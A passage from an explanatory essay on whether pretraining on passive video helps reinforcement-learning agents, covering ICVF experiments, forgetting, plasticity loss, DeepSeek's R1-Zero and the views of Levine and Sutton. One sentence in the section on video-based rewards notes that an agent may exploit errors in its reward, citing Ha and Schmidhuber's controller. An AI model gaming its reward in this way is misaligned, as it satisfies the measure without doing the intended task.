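The method's estimates are too optimistic when outcomes are random. If a gust of wind happens to blow a robot towards the goal, for example, the update treats that step as a good choice. Ghosh and colleagues note this bias, although they found it was not a major problem in their experiments.

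### Mazes, other bodies and YouTube

In the first test, AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to the far corner. The model trained on a million observations without actions or rewards. Each observation was a list of 29 numbers, so the encoder did not have to find the robot in an image. The agent then learned the task from 250,000 recorded steps that included actions and rewards. The table shows average scores over five runs on two mazes, each with two kinds of recordings.

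| Pretraining | Medium, diverse | Medium, play | Large, diverse | Large, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| CURL | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Temporal contrastive learning | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Inverse model that labels the passive data | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| ICVF | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Oracle with all actions and rewards | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

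On the large maze with diverse recordings, ICVF raised the score from 0.18 to 0.32, more than half the way to the oracle's 0.42. Both scores have an uncertainty of about 0.11, so this comparison is not decisive, but ICVF beat no pretraining in all four columns. Other kinds of pretraining sometimes lowered the score. CURL, which only matches altered copies of the same observation, scored 0.03 on the large maze with play recordings, while an agent without pretraining scored 0.26.

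Labelling the passive data with an inverse model worked as well as ICVF on the large mazes. This setting is ideal for an inverse model, because the labelled and unlabelled recordings showed the same robot in the same maze.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested which parts of ICVF mattered. When the model learned about only the recorded robot's intention, scores fell on the large mazes but not on the medium ones. An ordinary network used in place of the three-part product estimated the ICVF more accurately, but its representation was less useful to the agent. A decoder recovered the robot's position from φ with an error of 2 per cent, joint angles with 15 per cent and joint velocities with 40 per cent. The representation kept mainly what determines where the robot can go next and lost much of the detail about its legs.

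A second test pretrained on video of agents whose bodies differed from that of the agent trained later. In XMagical, an agent seen from above pushes three blocks into a target zone. The agent can be a gripper or a stick of one of three lengths. Ghosh and colleagues pretrained on video of the three sticks, then trained a gripper on 10,000 labelled steps. Only ICVF led to good performance. The inverse model had done decently with video of the gripper itself, but it failed completely here because it predicted the wrong gripper actions for the sticks' movements. By contrast, a goal such as "the blocks are in the zone" looks the same whichever body pushes them.

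The third test is the most like watching television. For Pong, Breakout, Seaquest and Q*bert, Ghosh and colleagues collected about 90 minutes of YouTube video per game, cropped the screen, and converted the frames to the size and greyscale that Atari agents use. The videos still had odd colours, channel logos and text overlays, and one person had filmed the screen with a phone. The agent then learned from a 30-minute dataset with actions and rewards. In three of the four games, pretraining with ICVF did much better than every other method. The second-best method in these tests was APV's objective of predicting the next state, which is the closest of the methods to plain compression.

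In all three tests, the second stage was offline RL, in which the agent learns from fixed recordings without acting during training. The results therefore show that ICVF reduces the labelled data an agent needs, but they don't measure how much less the agent would need to play. An agent that can play during training might benefit less, since it can correct its value estimates by trying things out. The YouTube videos were also closely related to the task, unlike ordinary television. They showed the game the agent would learn, and Ghosh and colleagues left out videos of other versions and cut everything except the play.

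### Using video as a reward

Some methods skip learning a representation and turn video directly into a reward. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) pretrained a transformer on video that contained no actions or rewards, then used it to generate the reward for an agent. On Atari and Minecraft, agents trained on this reward alone did better than earlier methods of this kind, and on some tasks they did about as well as agents that received the game's own rewards. Baker and colleagues describe an earlier approach, by Aytar and others, in which an agent tries to match a series of waypoints taken from a video.

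A reward based on a video helps when the task's own rewards are rare, because the agent gets feedback long before it reaches a goal. But such a reward mostly teaches the agent to do what the video shows, so it helps little with tasks the video doesn't include. The agent may also learn to exploit errors in the reward, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited errors in how its world model simulated fireballs.

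## What happens to pretrained knowledge once reward training begins

Ghosh and colleagues' agents learned their tasks from fixed recordings. When an agent learns by playing, its behaviour determines which frames it sees next, and training on those frames changes the weights that store what it learned from video. This is probably why Seo and colleagues gained little by copying a pretrained video model into an ordinary Dreamer agent.

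### Freezing the encoder

Reward training can't damage frozen weights, and a frozen encoder gives each frame the same representation throughout, so the policy has a steady input. *SegDAC* (2025), which builds an agent on a frozen image-segmentation network, also keeps the network frozen for speed. The frozen network has to process each frame only once, whereas updating it would mean rerunning it on stored frames at every training step, which would be far too slow. According to the paper, full fine-tuning also often makes training less stable and can damage the encoder.

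But a frozen encoder can't learn to represent details it ignored in pretraining. Suppose two Breakout frames x and x′ differ only in the ball's position, and the pretrained encoder E ignores the ball. Then E(x) = E(x′), so π(E(x)) = π(E(x′)) for every policy π trained on top of E. The agent has to treat both frames alike, however much reward it loses.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) measures the effect of freezing a pretrained image encoder on the simulated robot-arm tasks of LIBERO. A policy succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time when its DINOv2 encoder could change during training. With the encoder frozen, success fell to 77.2 per cent, slightly below the 78.1 per cent of a policy whose encoder started from random weights. The R² of a probe for action-related detail fell from 0.81 to 0.24. In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), freezing the vision encoder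 of a larger robot model cut its success rate by 40 per cent. These policies learned from demonstrations that pair every frame with the right action, so the encoder got a clear training signal from the start. An agent learning from reward doesn't have that signal.

Results with reward are more mixed. In *TD-JEPA* (2025), agents pretrain their representations without rewards and then adapt to new tasks. Frozen representations sometimes worked better than full fine-tuning when a simulated ant had to walk through a maze, but they worked worse in the DeepMind Control Suite. Freezing only the convolutional filters, the layers that detect small local patterns, closed much of that gap. For the DINOv2 encoder that performed best with a new table texture, Jones and colleagues similarly trained only the last quarter of the layers, at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the rest of the agent.

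### Forgetting what the agent has not reached yet

Fine-tuning can fill gaps in what the encoder learned, but the first updates use data collected by a policy that plays badly. An agent that keeps dying in the first room trains only on frames from that room. Because the same weights determine its behaviour in every room, each update also changes what it does in the tenth room, and it has no frames from there to correct the damage.

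In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide the states of a game into CLOSE, which the agent visits from the start, and FAR, which it can reach only through CLOSE. An agent pretrained only on FAR may lose its skill there while it learns the beginning of the game, a problem they call a state coverage gap. A slightly flawed copy of an expert can also forget, because of what they call an imperfect cloning gap. If the copy survives each room 90 per cent of the time, it reaches the twenty-first room in only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent of games, so it trains mostly on the early rooms and can forget the later ones.

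They tested both cases:

- NetHack is a dungeon game with random levels. The pretrained agent had learned to copy AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, from 115 billion recorded steps, and scored about 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning with reward made it worse, and it never recovered.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent pretrained on the game from Room 7 onwards and then had to play from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 fell while it learned the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps it reached Room 7 again and began to relearn it, but it didn't get back to its pretrained level.
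- In RoboticSequence, a simulated arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained agent could do the last two stages. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch.

In the robot task, the agent's success rate on the last stage was zero after 100,000 steps, although its policy still gave high probability to some of the right moves. When it later relearned the stage, it found a different solution. Forgetting occurred regardless of network size.

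Wołczyk and colleagues then tried four standard remedies. Two of them penalise the agent for moving away from its pretrained policy π*:

penalty = the average over states s of KL( π*(s) ‖ π(s) )

Behavioural cloning and kickstarting both penalise the agent for departing from its pretrained policy. Behavioural cloning averages this penalty over states stored from pretraining, while kickstarting averages it over the states the agent visits now. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)², which keeps each weight θᵢ near its pretrained value θᵢ*. Fᵢ is larger for weights that the pretrained policy depends on more, so EWC holds those weights more firmly. Episodic memory mixes examples from pretraining into the new training data.

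| Remedy | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge | RoboticSequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting | best, over 10,000 points | fails | fails |
| Behavioural cloning | second best, above the old record | best | best, all four stages in 80% of attempts |
| EWC | poor, declines after a while | learns faster than ordinary fine-tuning but levels off lower | third |
| Episodic memory | doesn't suit the algorithm | doesn't suit the algorithm | second |

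The score of 10,000 points in NetHack doubled the previous record for a neural network. Kickstarting fails in the other two tasks because it pulls the agent towards the pretrained policy even in the early stages, which the pretrained policy never learned, whereas behavioural cloning rehearses only the later stages. Behavioural cloning also preserved the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deep in the NetHack dungeon, which gives no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. Kickstarting struggled with the puzzle because the agent never got that far early in fine-tuning.

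These results strongly support forgetting as an explanation for failed transfer, because preventing it restored the benefit. But the agents started with a pretrained policy, and pretraining an encoder on passive video doesn't produce one. The closest equivalent for an encoder would be to keep training it on the old video while the agent learns from reward. Wołczyk and colleagues also count APV's stacked design, which leaves the video model in place below a new one, as a way of retaining knowledge. They warn that retention can hurt if the pretrained policy is poor, because it stops the agent from improving.

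### The switch to live play

Newer work concentrates on the moment when an agent trained on recordings starts to act, because its performance often collapses then. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common precaution of letting the agent collect some play before the first update, so that early updates are less likely to overwrite old knowledge. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), neither this nor changing the number of updates per step reliably prevents the collapse. Its method instead penalises distance from the pretrained policy on newly visited states, then gradually removes the penalty. This is close to kickstarting, so it probably has the same weakness when the pretrained policy has learned nothing about the early states.

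In *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), six agents collapsed because of a loss term that trains the policy to copy its data. Once the old recordings were gone, they went on copying their own recent play. The paper also tested whether the optimiser caused the collapse, since it keeps running averages of past gradients and could carry them over from the old data. Resetting the averages at the switch did not help any of the six recover.

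Other remedies add new parts and change the pretrained ones less. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function and trains it on old recordings and a small sample of new play before fine-tuning begins. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. It also notes that VPT's reward training collapsed without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy.

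### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its plasticity, or ability to learn new things. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if training improves it less effectively than it would improve a newly initialised one. An agent can lose plasticity without forgetting anything, and a remedy for forgetting, such as freezing the weights, won't necessarily help.

Pretraining can hurt later learning even in simple image classification. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), networks trained to convergence on half of the images and then on all of them did worse on new images than networks trained on all of them from the start. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) found the same gap after only five to ten passes through the first part of the data.

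Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed the effect on Atari in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their Rainbow agent played a fixed cycle of games, 20 million frames at a time, and kept its weights from one game to the next. Each time it returned to a game, it learned more slowly and usually ended with a worse policy. In some games it eventually stopped improving. The team estimated from the agent's first visit to each game that an agent restarted at every switch would have done better, but they did not run one.

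In the game Alien, the agent's weights changed less on each visit, even though its errors stayed large, and fewer and fewer of its units were active. The usual unit outputs max(x, 0), so when its input x is negative, it outputs zero and passes back no gradient, and the weights that feed it don't change. Abbas and colleagues replaced each unit with a pair, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), so that one of the two is active whenever x isn't zero. This change helped the agent keep learning. Plasticity loss was also milder between similar tasks. When the agent cycled through variants of one game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores.

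A network can lose its ability to learn even when its task never changes. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random weights. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it largely prevented the collapse.

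*AltNet* lists inactive units and growing weights among the symptoms of a network losing its ability to learn, but the cause is still unknown. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) emphasises weight growth. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 per cent but a weight of 1 by only 1 per cent, so a network with large weights learns as if its learning rate had fallen. Raising the rate can restore much of that ability. This slowdown may be part of what went wrong in the 2016 thesis on Atari autoencoders, where pretraining left the weights too large for the DQN's settings.

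*Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that pretraining on recordings reduces a policy's plasticity, its ability to keep learning. Its method, REFIT, trains a new, partly frozen network to imitate the pretrained policy, then continues training with the new network. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found that plasticity loss is most pronounced early in reward training, when an agent is supposed to benefit from pretraining.

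Long training on video does not always have this effect. *XPACE* (2026) describes a robot model that trained on video alone before it learned actions. Its developers saved copies after an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the video, and gave each the same training on recorded actions. Every copy predicted actions better than a version that skipped the video. But learning from recorded actions is supervised, and plasticity loss may matter less there than in learning from reward. Most of the evidence for plasticity loss comes from data that changes over time, whereas developers usually shuffle their video. Carmack's television would arrive in order, which makes it more like Abbas and colleagues' cycle of games.

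### Gato and Boxing

Carmack cites DeepMind's Gato, which learned to imitate recorded behaviour on hundreds of tasks, as an example of transfer gone wrong. Keen Technologies' talk notes link the failure to loss of plasticity. *Gato's generalisation*, an Alignment Forum essay, reports that fine-tuning was fast when pretraining had included closely related tasks and slow when it had not. It also reports that every kind of pretraining made learning worse on Boxing, the only Atari game DeepMind held back for this test.

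Gato's negative transfer was real, but it concerns only one game, Boxing. Gato also learned Boxing from demonstrations, not from reward, so the result is weak evidence about sample efficiency in Carmack's sense. It is unclear whether a loss of plasticity was the cause, because a network that had become generally hard to train should have struggled with the related tasks too. Interference from unrelated data seems at least as likely.

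Other models of this kind did benefit from earlier games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned to copy human players from video of many games, using actions that another network extracted from the footage. In two games it had never seen, it completed 10 per cent and 25 per cent more tasks, in relative terms, than a model trained from scratch. On some kinds of task with only 30 hours of data, the gain reached 52 per cent. *Multi game Transformers* describes agents pretrained on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned on a small amount of data from five others. Its developers concluded that good transfer depends on modelling the recorded actions in the right way, which a model trained on passive data can't do.

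### Situations that the recordings never showed

Some failures occur because the pretrained model never had the necessary knowledge, not because its weights were damaged. Video of experts rarely shows what happens after a bad mistake, and video of beginners doesn't show the later levels. A learning agent needs to know about both, and what it needs changes as it improves. Jones and colleagues saw this in DreamerV3, whose error in predicting the next state fell and then rose during training. They attribute the rise to the improving policy, which reached new states with more complicated behaviour.

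An agent can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own errors. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect by training two Atari agents together. The active agent played the game, and both agents learned from its experience, including all the actions and rewards, using the same batches in the same order. The passive agent, which had the same design but different starting weights, still did far worse than the active one in all but the easiest games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75 per cent of states, on average over 57 games.

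The passive agent tends to misjudge moves that the active agent seldom makes. Suppose the active agent chooses at random among four moves 1 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the move it thinks best. Each of the other three moves then appears in only 0.25 per cent of visits to a situation. Suppose also that the best move is worth 10 and a bad one 8, but the passive network has seen the bad one so seldom that it estimates its value at 10.5. The passive agent will choose the bad move every time. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would make the move, see a worse result than it expected and correct the estimate.

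Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation. The gap shrank when the active agent made more random moves. It disappeared when half of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and even 10 to 20 per cent helped a lot. Giving the passive agent the same learning targets as the active one helped only a little, so errors in the targets were not the main cause.

They also copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's continuing play. The copy started with the same weights, but its performance soon collapsed, even when it was trained only to predict the original's returns. The copy predicted those returns accurately but was wrong about moves the original seldom made. A network that started this prediction task from random weights also learned to predict the returns well, but it never played better than chance.

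This is strong evidence that an agent can't learn reliable values just by watching another agent, at least without extra safeguards, and a passive observer of video has even less information. But when the passive agent shared all but its last layer with the active agent and trained only that layer, it played about as well as the active one. It could therefore learn values from another agent's experience when it had a good representation, but that representation came from the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues did not test the television hypothesis, which would require a passively trained representation and a value layer that learns from the agent's own play.

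Hung and colleagues found a similar difference between values and representations in robots. Value estimates from demonstrations go out of date as the policy improves, so they discarded most of the pretrained value network and kept only the image encoder and the first layer above it. In a PPO test that kept only the encoder, the average success rate on three tasks was 96.8 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent from random starting weights. Because the demonstrations all end in success, the position of the arm is enough to predict progress, and a network trained on them alone can fit its targets without using the image much. Hung and colleagues therefore also trained the network to rank good actions above others, which depends on where the objects are. All of this requires recorded actions and rewards, so it is not evidence that pretraining on passive video helps.

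### When rewards are rare

In the simplest form of value learning, the agent moves its value estimate V(s) for a state s towards r + γ·V(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If it has never received a reward, then V = 0 everywhere fits all its experience perfectly, however good its encoder is. Random play may almost never find a first reward. In Minecraft, for example, collecting a log takes 60 attacks in a row. An agent that has learned from television what keys, doors and ladders look like still has to find out that this game rewards it for taking the key.

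Carmack thinks frequent rewards are the exception in real tasks. He says any Atari game becomes a hard exploration problem if the agent receives only its total score at the end. In that setting, a good representation helps most after the first success, when the agent can generalise from it to similar situations. A world model that takes actions as input can also predict where a sequence of moves would lead, but its reward predictor has no rewards to learn from until the agent finds one.

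A common solution is to reward the agent for novelty. In Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues used a bonus based on how badly one network predicts the output of a second, random network for the current frame. The error is large for unfamiliar frames and shrinks as the agent sees more of them. Among agents with this bonus, those that also had a remedy against forgetting explored more rooms, so retained knowledge helps exploration once the agent has learned how to act on it. APV used passive knowledge more directly by computing its bonus from the pretrained video model. But the bonus also helped without video pretraining. Rewarding novelty can also lead an agent to things that are new but useless.

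Demonstrations are more direct because they contain the rewarding sequence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *VRL3*, train a simulated robot hand first on ImageNet photographs, then on a limited number of expert demonstrations, and finally on reward. On tasks with rare rewards, their system was on average 780 per cent more sample-efficient than the previous best. Because that comparison covers the whole system, it doesn't show how much the photographs contributed. Hung and colleagues' experiments come closer to separating the effects of visual pretraining and demonstrations. In their main tests, which used the EXPO algorithm, the agents had successful demonstrations in their training data from the start, so they didn't have to find the first reward by chance. Pretraining the encoder on general images or on the order of video frames still made little difference.

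## Other observation streams: text and animal experience

Visual pretraining often made little difference to robots and game-playing agents that already had demonstrations or a well-tuned design, but language models gain enormously from pretraining. Developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, which amounts to compressing it, and then train it with RL to solve problems. It is less clear what this shows about learning by watching, because text, unlike film of a street, records someone's choices.

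### From prediction straight to reward

Most developers put a supervised stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to copy good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that stage for one model, R1-Zero. The model is dated, but few cases in language come as close to testing passive learning followed directly by reinforcement learning.

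The starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. In the RL stage, the prompt asks the model to reason first and then answer. The model writes sixteen answers to each question, and a program checks them against the known solution. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with a second reward for following the format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

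Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and all of them follow the format. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the weights change to make the right ones more likely. If all sixteen are wrong, they tie, and the model learns nothing from that question.

Before RL, the model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, or about 5 out of 30. After 10,400 training steps it solved 77.9 per cent, or roughly 23. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised this to 86.7 per cent. Some of the gain from training came suddenly at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model and went through ordinary supervised training and RL, scored 39.2 per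 cent.

The improvement was mostly on the kinds of tasks that earned reward. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 87.1 to 88.8, and the score on a test of following instructions fell from 58.6 to 46.6.

The two-stage test requires an agent trained from scratch. DeepSeek doesn't report one, but such an agent would almost certainly never have produced a correct answer. An untrained network picks tokens more or less at random, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular three-token sequence is about 1 in 10¹⁵. R1-Zero's whole training run produced only about 5.3 million answers. Baker and colleagues' random Minecraft agent had the same trouble collecting its first log.

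So pretraining made the task learnable, but it is less clear what it contributed. DeepSeek's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many worked solutions. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose. DeepSeek also says that the base model can already produce plausible candidate solutions, and that RL finds the good ones and makes them more frequent.

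Some behaviour seen during RL also seems to come from pretraining. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during RL, when R1-Zero began to write "wait" and go back over its own steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found the same behaviour in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL. A smaller sign of pretraining's influence is that R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in the middle of its reasoning, which DeepSeek attributes to a base model trained mostly on those two languages.

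DeepSeek also ran a control for the model-written answers. It gave about 10,000 steps of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version with ordinary instruction training. Copying other reasoning models therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Qwen2-Math is a specialised mathematics model, so it had presumably been trained on many human solutions.

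How much RL achieves depends heavily on the model it starts from. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek concluded that the base model has to be large, but later results suggest that other factors matter too. The table combines figures from DeepSeek and from Liu and colleagues with a Xiaomi model's score listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work. In each case RL started directly from the pretrained model.

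| Base model | Weights | AIME 2024 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion | 77.9% |
| MiMo-7B-Base | 7 billion | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 billion | 43.3% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | 22.3% |

Three models of the same size score between 22 and 56 per cent after RL, and one of them beats a model more than four times as large. The RL recipes also differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of pretraining, and it doesn't give the scores before RL. Isolating that effect requires models whose training data is fully known.

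### What the model must have read beforehand

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built such models in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Each has 100 million weights and learned from synthetic arithmetic word problems, which a program generates with step-by-step solutions. The program controls how many operations a problem needs and the story it is set in, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final result are right.

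In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the base model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of it with RL, each on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 answers is right.

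The design depends on the difference between these measures. If each attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time, at least one of 128 independent attempts will succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. RL that raises the 5 per cent to 90 therefore improves pass@1 a lot but barely changes pass@128, because the model could already solve the problem and has only become more reliable.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42 per cent, provided it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the range in the model's pretraining data. The model solved much harder problems too rarely for RL to learn from them.

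Zhang and colleagues use this to explain a disagreement. Yang Yue and others had found that the advantage of RL-trained models disappears on ordinary mathematics and coding tests when each model gets many attempts, and concluded that RL only refines what pretraining supplied. Other groups had found large gains on made-up tasks. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied RL directly to a range of base models, also reports genuine improvement, and finds that the models' inherent abilities affect the outcome. Zhang and colleagues argue that the results differ because the groups' tests differed in how closely they resembled the pretraining data. This seems right to me, though a 100-million-weight model trained only on arithmetic is very different from DeepSeek's.

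The second experiment is more relevant to watching television. The base model was pretrained on problems of every length in one kind of story, A, and a small number of the simplest problems in another, B. RL then used problems with up to 20 operations, half from A and half from B. When B made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the skill to B, despite training on B problems. With 1 per cent, the skill transferred, up to the hardest problems, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 per cent.

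A model that has never read a story of type B probably almost never solves one, so RL has almost no successes to learn from. If something similar holds for video, a few hours of footage that resembles the game might help more than thousands of hours that don't. This comparison is tentative, because story A already contained the whole skill and only the wording of story B was new.

The third experiment tested whether more prediction could replace some of the reward training. After ordinary pretraining, some copies of the model went through "mid-training", in which they learned to predict the text of solved problems with 11 to 14 operations. Others got RL on the same range, and the rest got a mixture, all within the same compute budget. On problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, mostly mid-training with light RL gave the best pass@1. On the hardest problems, a modest amount of mid-training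 followed by heavy RL did best, outperforming RL alone by 10.8 per cent.

This is cleaner evidence than R1-Zero that plain prediction can replace some learning from reward. But the model was predicting complete worked solutions to problems just like the ones it would later face, which a robotics researcher would call demonstrations.

### A text is a record of actions

Much of the difficulty of learning from passive video arises because it doesn't record actions. Text avoids this problem because a language model's observations and its later actions are both tokens, so a written page is a complete list of its author's actions.

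The mathematics is the same too. The loss that Baker and colleagues used to copy Minecraft players adds up −ln π for each action, and the code length of a text adds up −log₂ p for each token. If the observations and the actions are the same tokens, these are the same loss apart from the unit. A language model is compressing and imitating at once. (Othello-GPT was in this position as well, since it read the players' moves and never saw the board.)

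Taken literally, the strict hypothesis is very strongly supported by text. The training objective is pure compression, nobody designed it for control, and it makes later learning from reward practical where it was impossible before. But the benefit may come from learning to imitate the people who wrote the text, and an ordinary stream of video frames doesn't offer that. Success with text is therefore poor evidence that a model would get the same benefit from compressing television.

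Text contains no reward signal, and it usually omits the author's false starts and private reasons. It also does not show what happened after the author acted on what they wrote, unless someone recorded that too.

### Levine's cave

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, worked with Ghosh on the intention-conditioned value function. In June 2025, he published an essay in his newsletter *Learning and Control*, "Language Models in Plato's Cave", about why language models succeeded where video models failed. One might have expected the reverse, because video is plentiful and contains far more detail about the physical world than text does, and a model that predicts video should have to learn how that world works.

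In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Levine notes that scientists trust a theory more when it is simple and powerful, as Hooke's law is for springs. He first considers whether the same reasoning applies to the mind: if a simple training algorithm gives a machine abilities like those of the human mind, perhaps the mind learns by something like that algorithm.

Levine prefers another explanation. In his view, people acquired their abilities by living in the world and then wrote, so a model that predicts their text is indirectly reconstructing the mental processes that produced it. He compares the internet to the wall of Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, with human thinking casting the shadows. Video frames record what happened without anyone's thoughts about it, so a video model would have to work out for itself what people already knew when they wrote.

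If he is right, language models acquired the results of human learning but not the ability to learn as humans do, and their success is no reason to expect models trained on video to do as well. Robots would still have to learn from their own experience.

The argument fits most of the evidence on video. Video models have achieved more than the word "failed" suggests, but only with help from recorded actions. V-JEPA 2 could not plan until it had trained on robot data that included actions, and Dreamer 4 also relied on recorded actions to obtain diamonds in Minecraft.

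I am less sure about Levine's brain-scan analogy. A program generated the text in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, including the solutions, and prediction followed by RL also worked there. Perhaps text is useful just because it spells out the steps from a problem to an answer. This claim is weaker than Levine's but has the same consequence for video, since a film shows the ball going in but not the steps by which the player chose the shot.

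Other researchers think video has been neglected. In *Position: Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024), Yang, Walker and colleagues observe that language models have had a large effect on the world while video generation has mostly served entertainment. They call this a missed opportunity, because video holds physical information that is hard to put into words. A team from Meta and New York University also argues for going beyond text. According to The Decoder, they describe text as a lossy compression of reality and, drawing on Plato's cave, think language models have learned to talk about shadows without ever seeing the objects. They trained models on text, images and video together from the start.

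These replies are compatible with most of what Levine says. Video holds information that text lacks, but predicting video isn't necessarily a good way to extract it, because a model that can predict exactly how a cup falls may still be unable to pick one up.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton's objection applies to both text and video. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he argued that prior knowledge only makes sense where there is some truth to check it against. In RL, the reward defines the right thing to do, so an agent can find out whether what it was told is correct. Someone who models the world can check predictions against what happens. Language models, he said, have no such ground truth because they don't predict what will happen next, such as how a person will reply to them.

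Patel answered that a model will predict what the user is likely to say if asked. Sutton objected that a model can answer that question like any other, but it isn't surprised when the user says something else, and it doesn't change as a result.

Sutton's claim is wrong as a description of pretraining. The model assigns a probability to the next token, the actual token follows, and the size of the surprise, −log₂ p, determines how the weights change. His claim is better supported after pretraining, because most models' weights stay fixed once people are using them. Even in pretraining, the next token is whatever the author wrote, regardless of what the model would have written. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive Atari agent also learned from data that its own choices didn't affect, and it played far worse than the active one.

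The other part of the objection concerns goals. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls having a goal a central part of mind and intelligence. A model trained only to predict has no goal in his sense.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that systems trained only to minimise prediction error, with no reward term, still learn powerful abstractions because they have to compress their data. V-JEPA's representation of object permanence and Othello-GPT's representation of the board are examples. Sutton could accept this, because an abstraction doesn't tell an agent what to do. The question here is whether it helps the agent learn what to do.

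Patel's own reply is better. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, went back over the exchange a week or so later and tried to state Sutton's position at its strongest. He then told Dwarkesh Podcast listeners that imitation learning is "just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. This is nearly exact. Suppose a model writes one token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the author's. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave that token, and the direction in which p rises fastest is

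∇p = p · ∇ ln p

This is the direction in which pretraining moves the weights, scaled by p, so pretraining and RL are more similar than their names suggest. But pretraining rewards resembling an author, while RL rewards getting the answer right.

Patel asked whether imitation can help a model learn better from ground truth later. He thinks it obviously can, and R1-Zero supports this view. A program checks the model's answers and its own attempts have consequences, but without pretraining there would be no answers to check. Patel compares imitation to fossil fuel, which runs out but was not a dead end for civilisation. He also concedes a lot to Sutton, since he expects the systems that come after language models to be built on Sutton's vision.

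A mathematics answer key is fixed in advance, so it doesn't really test Sutton's view. A real test would need ground truth that arrives continually and changes, as it does in a life or a long game.

### Rats that knew the maze

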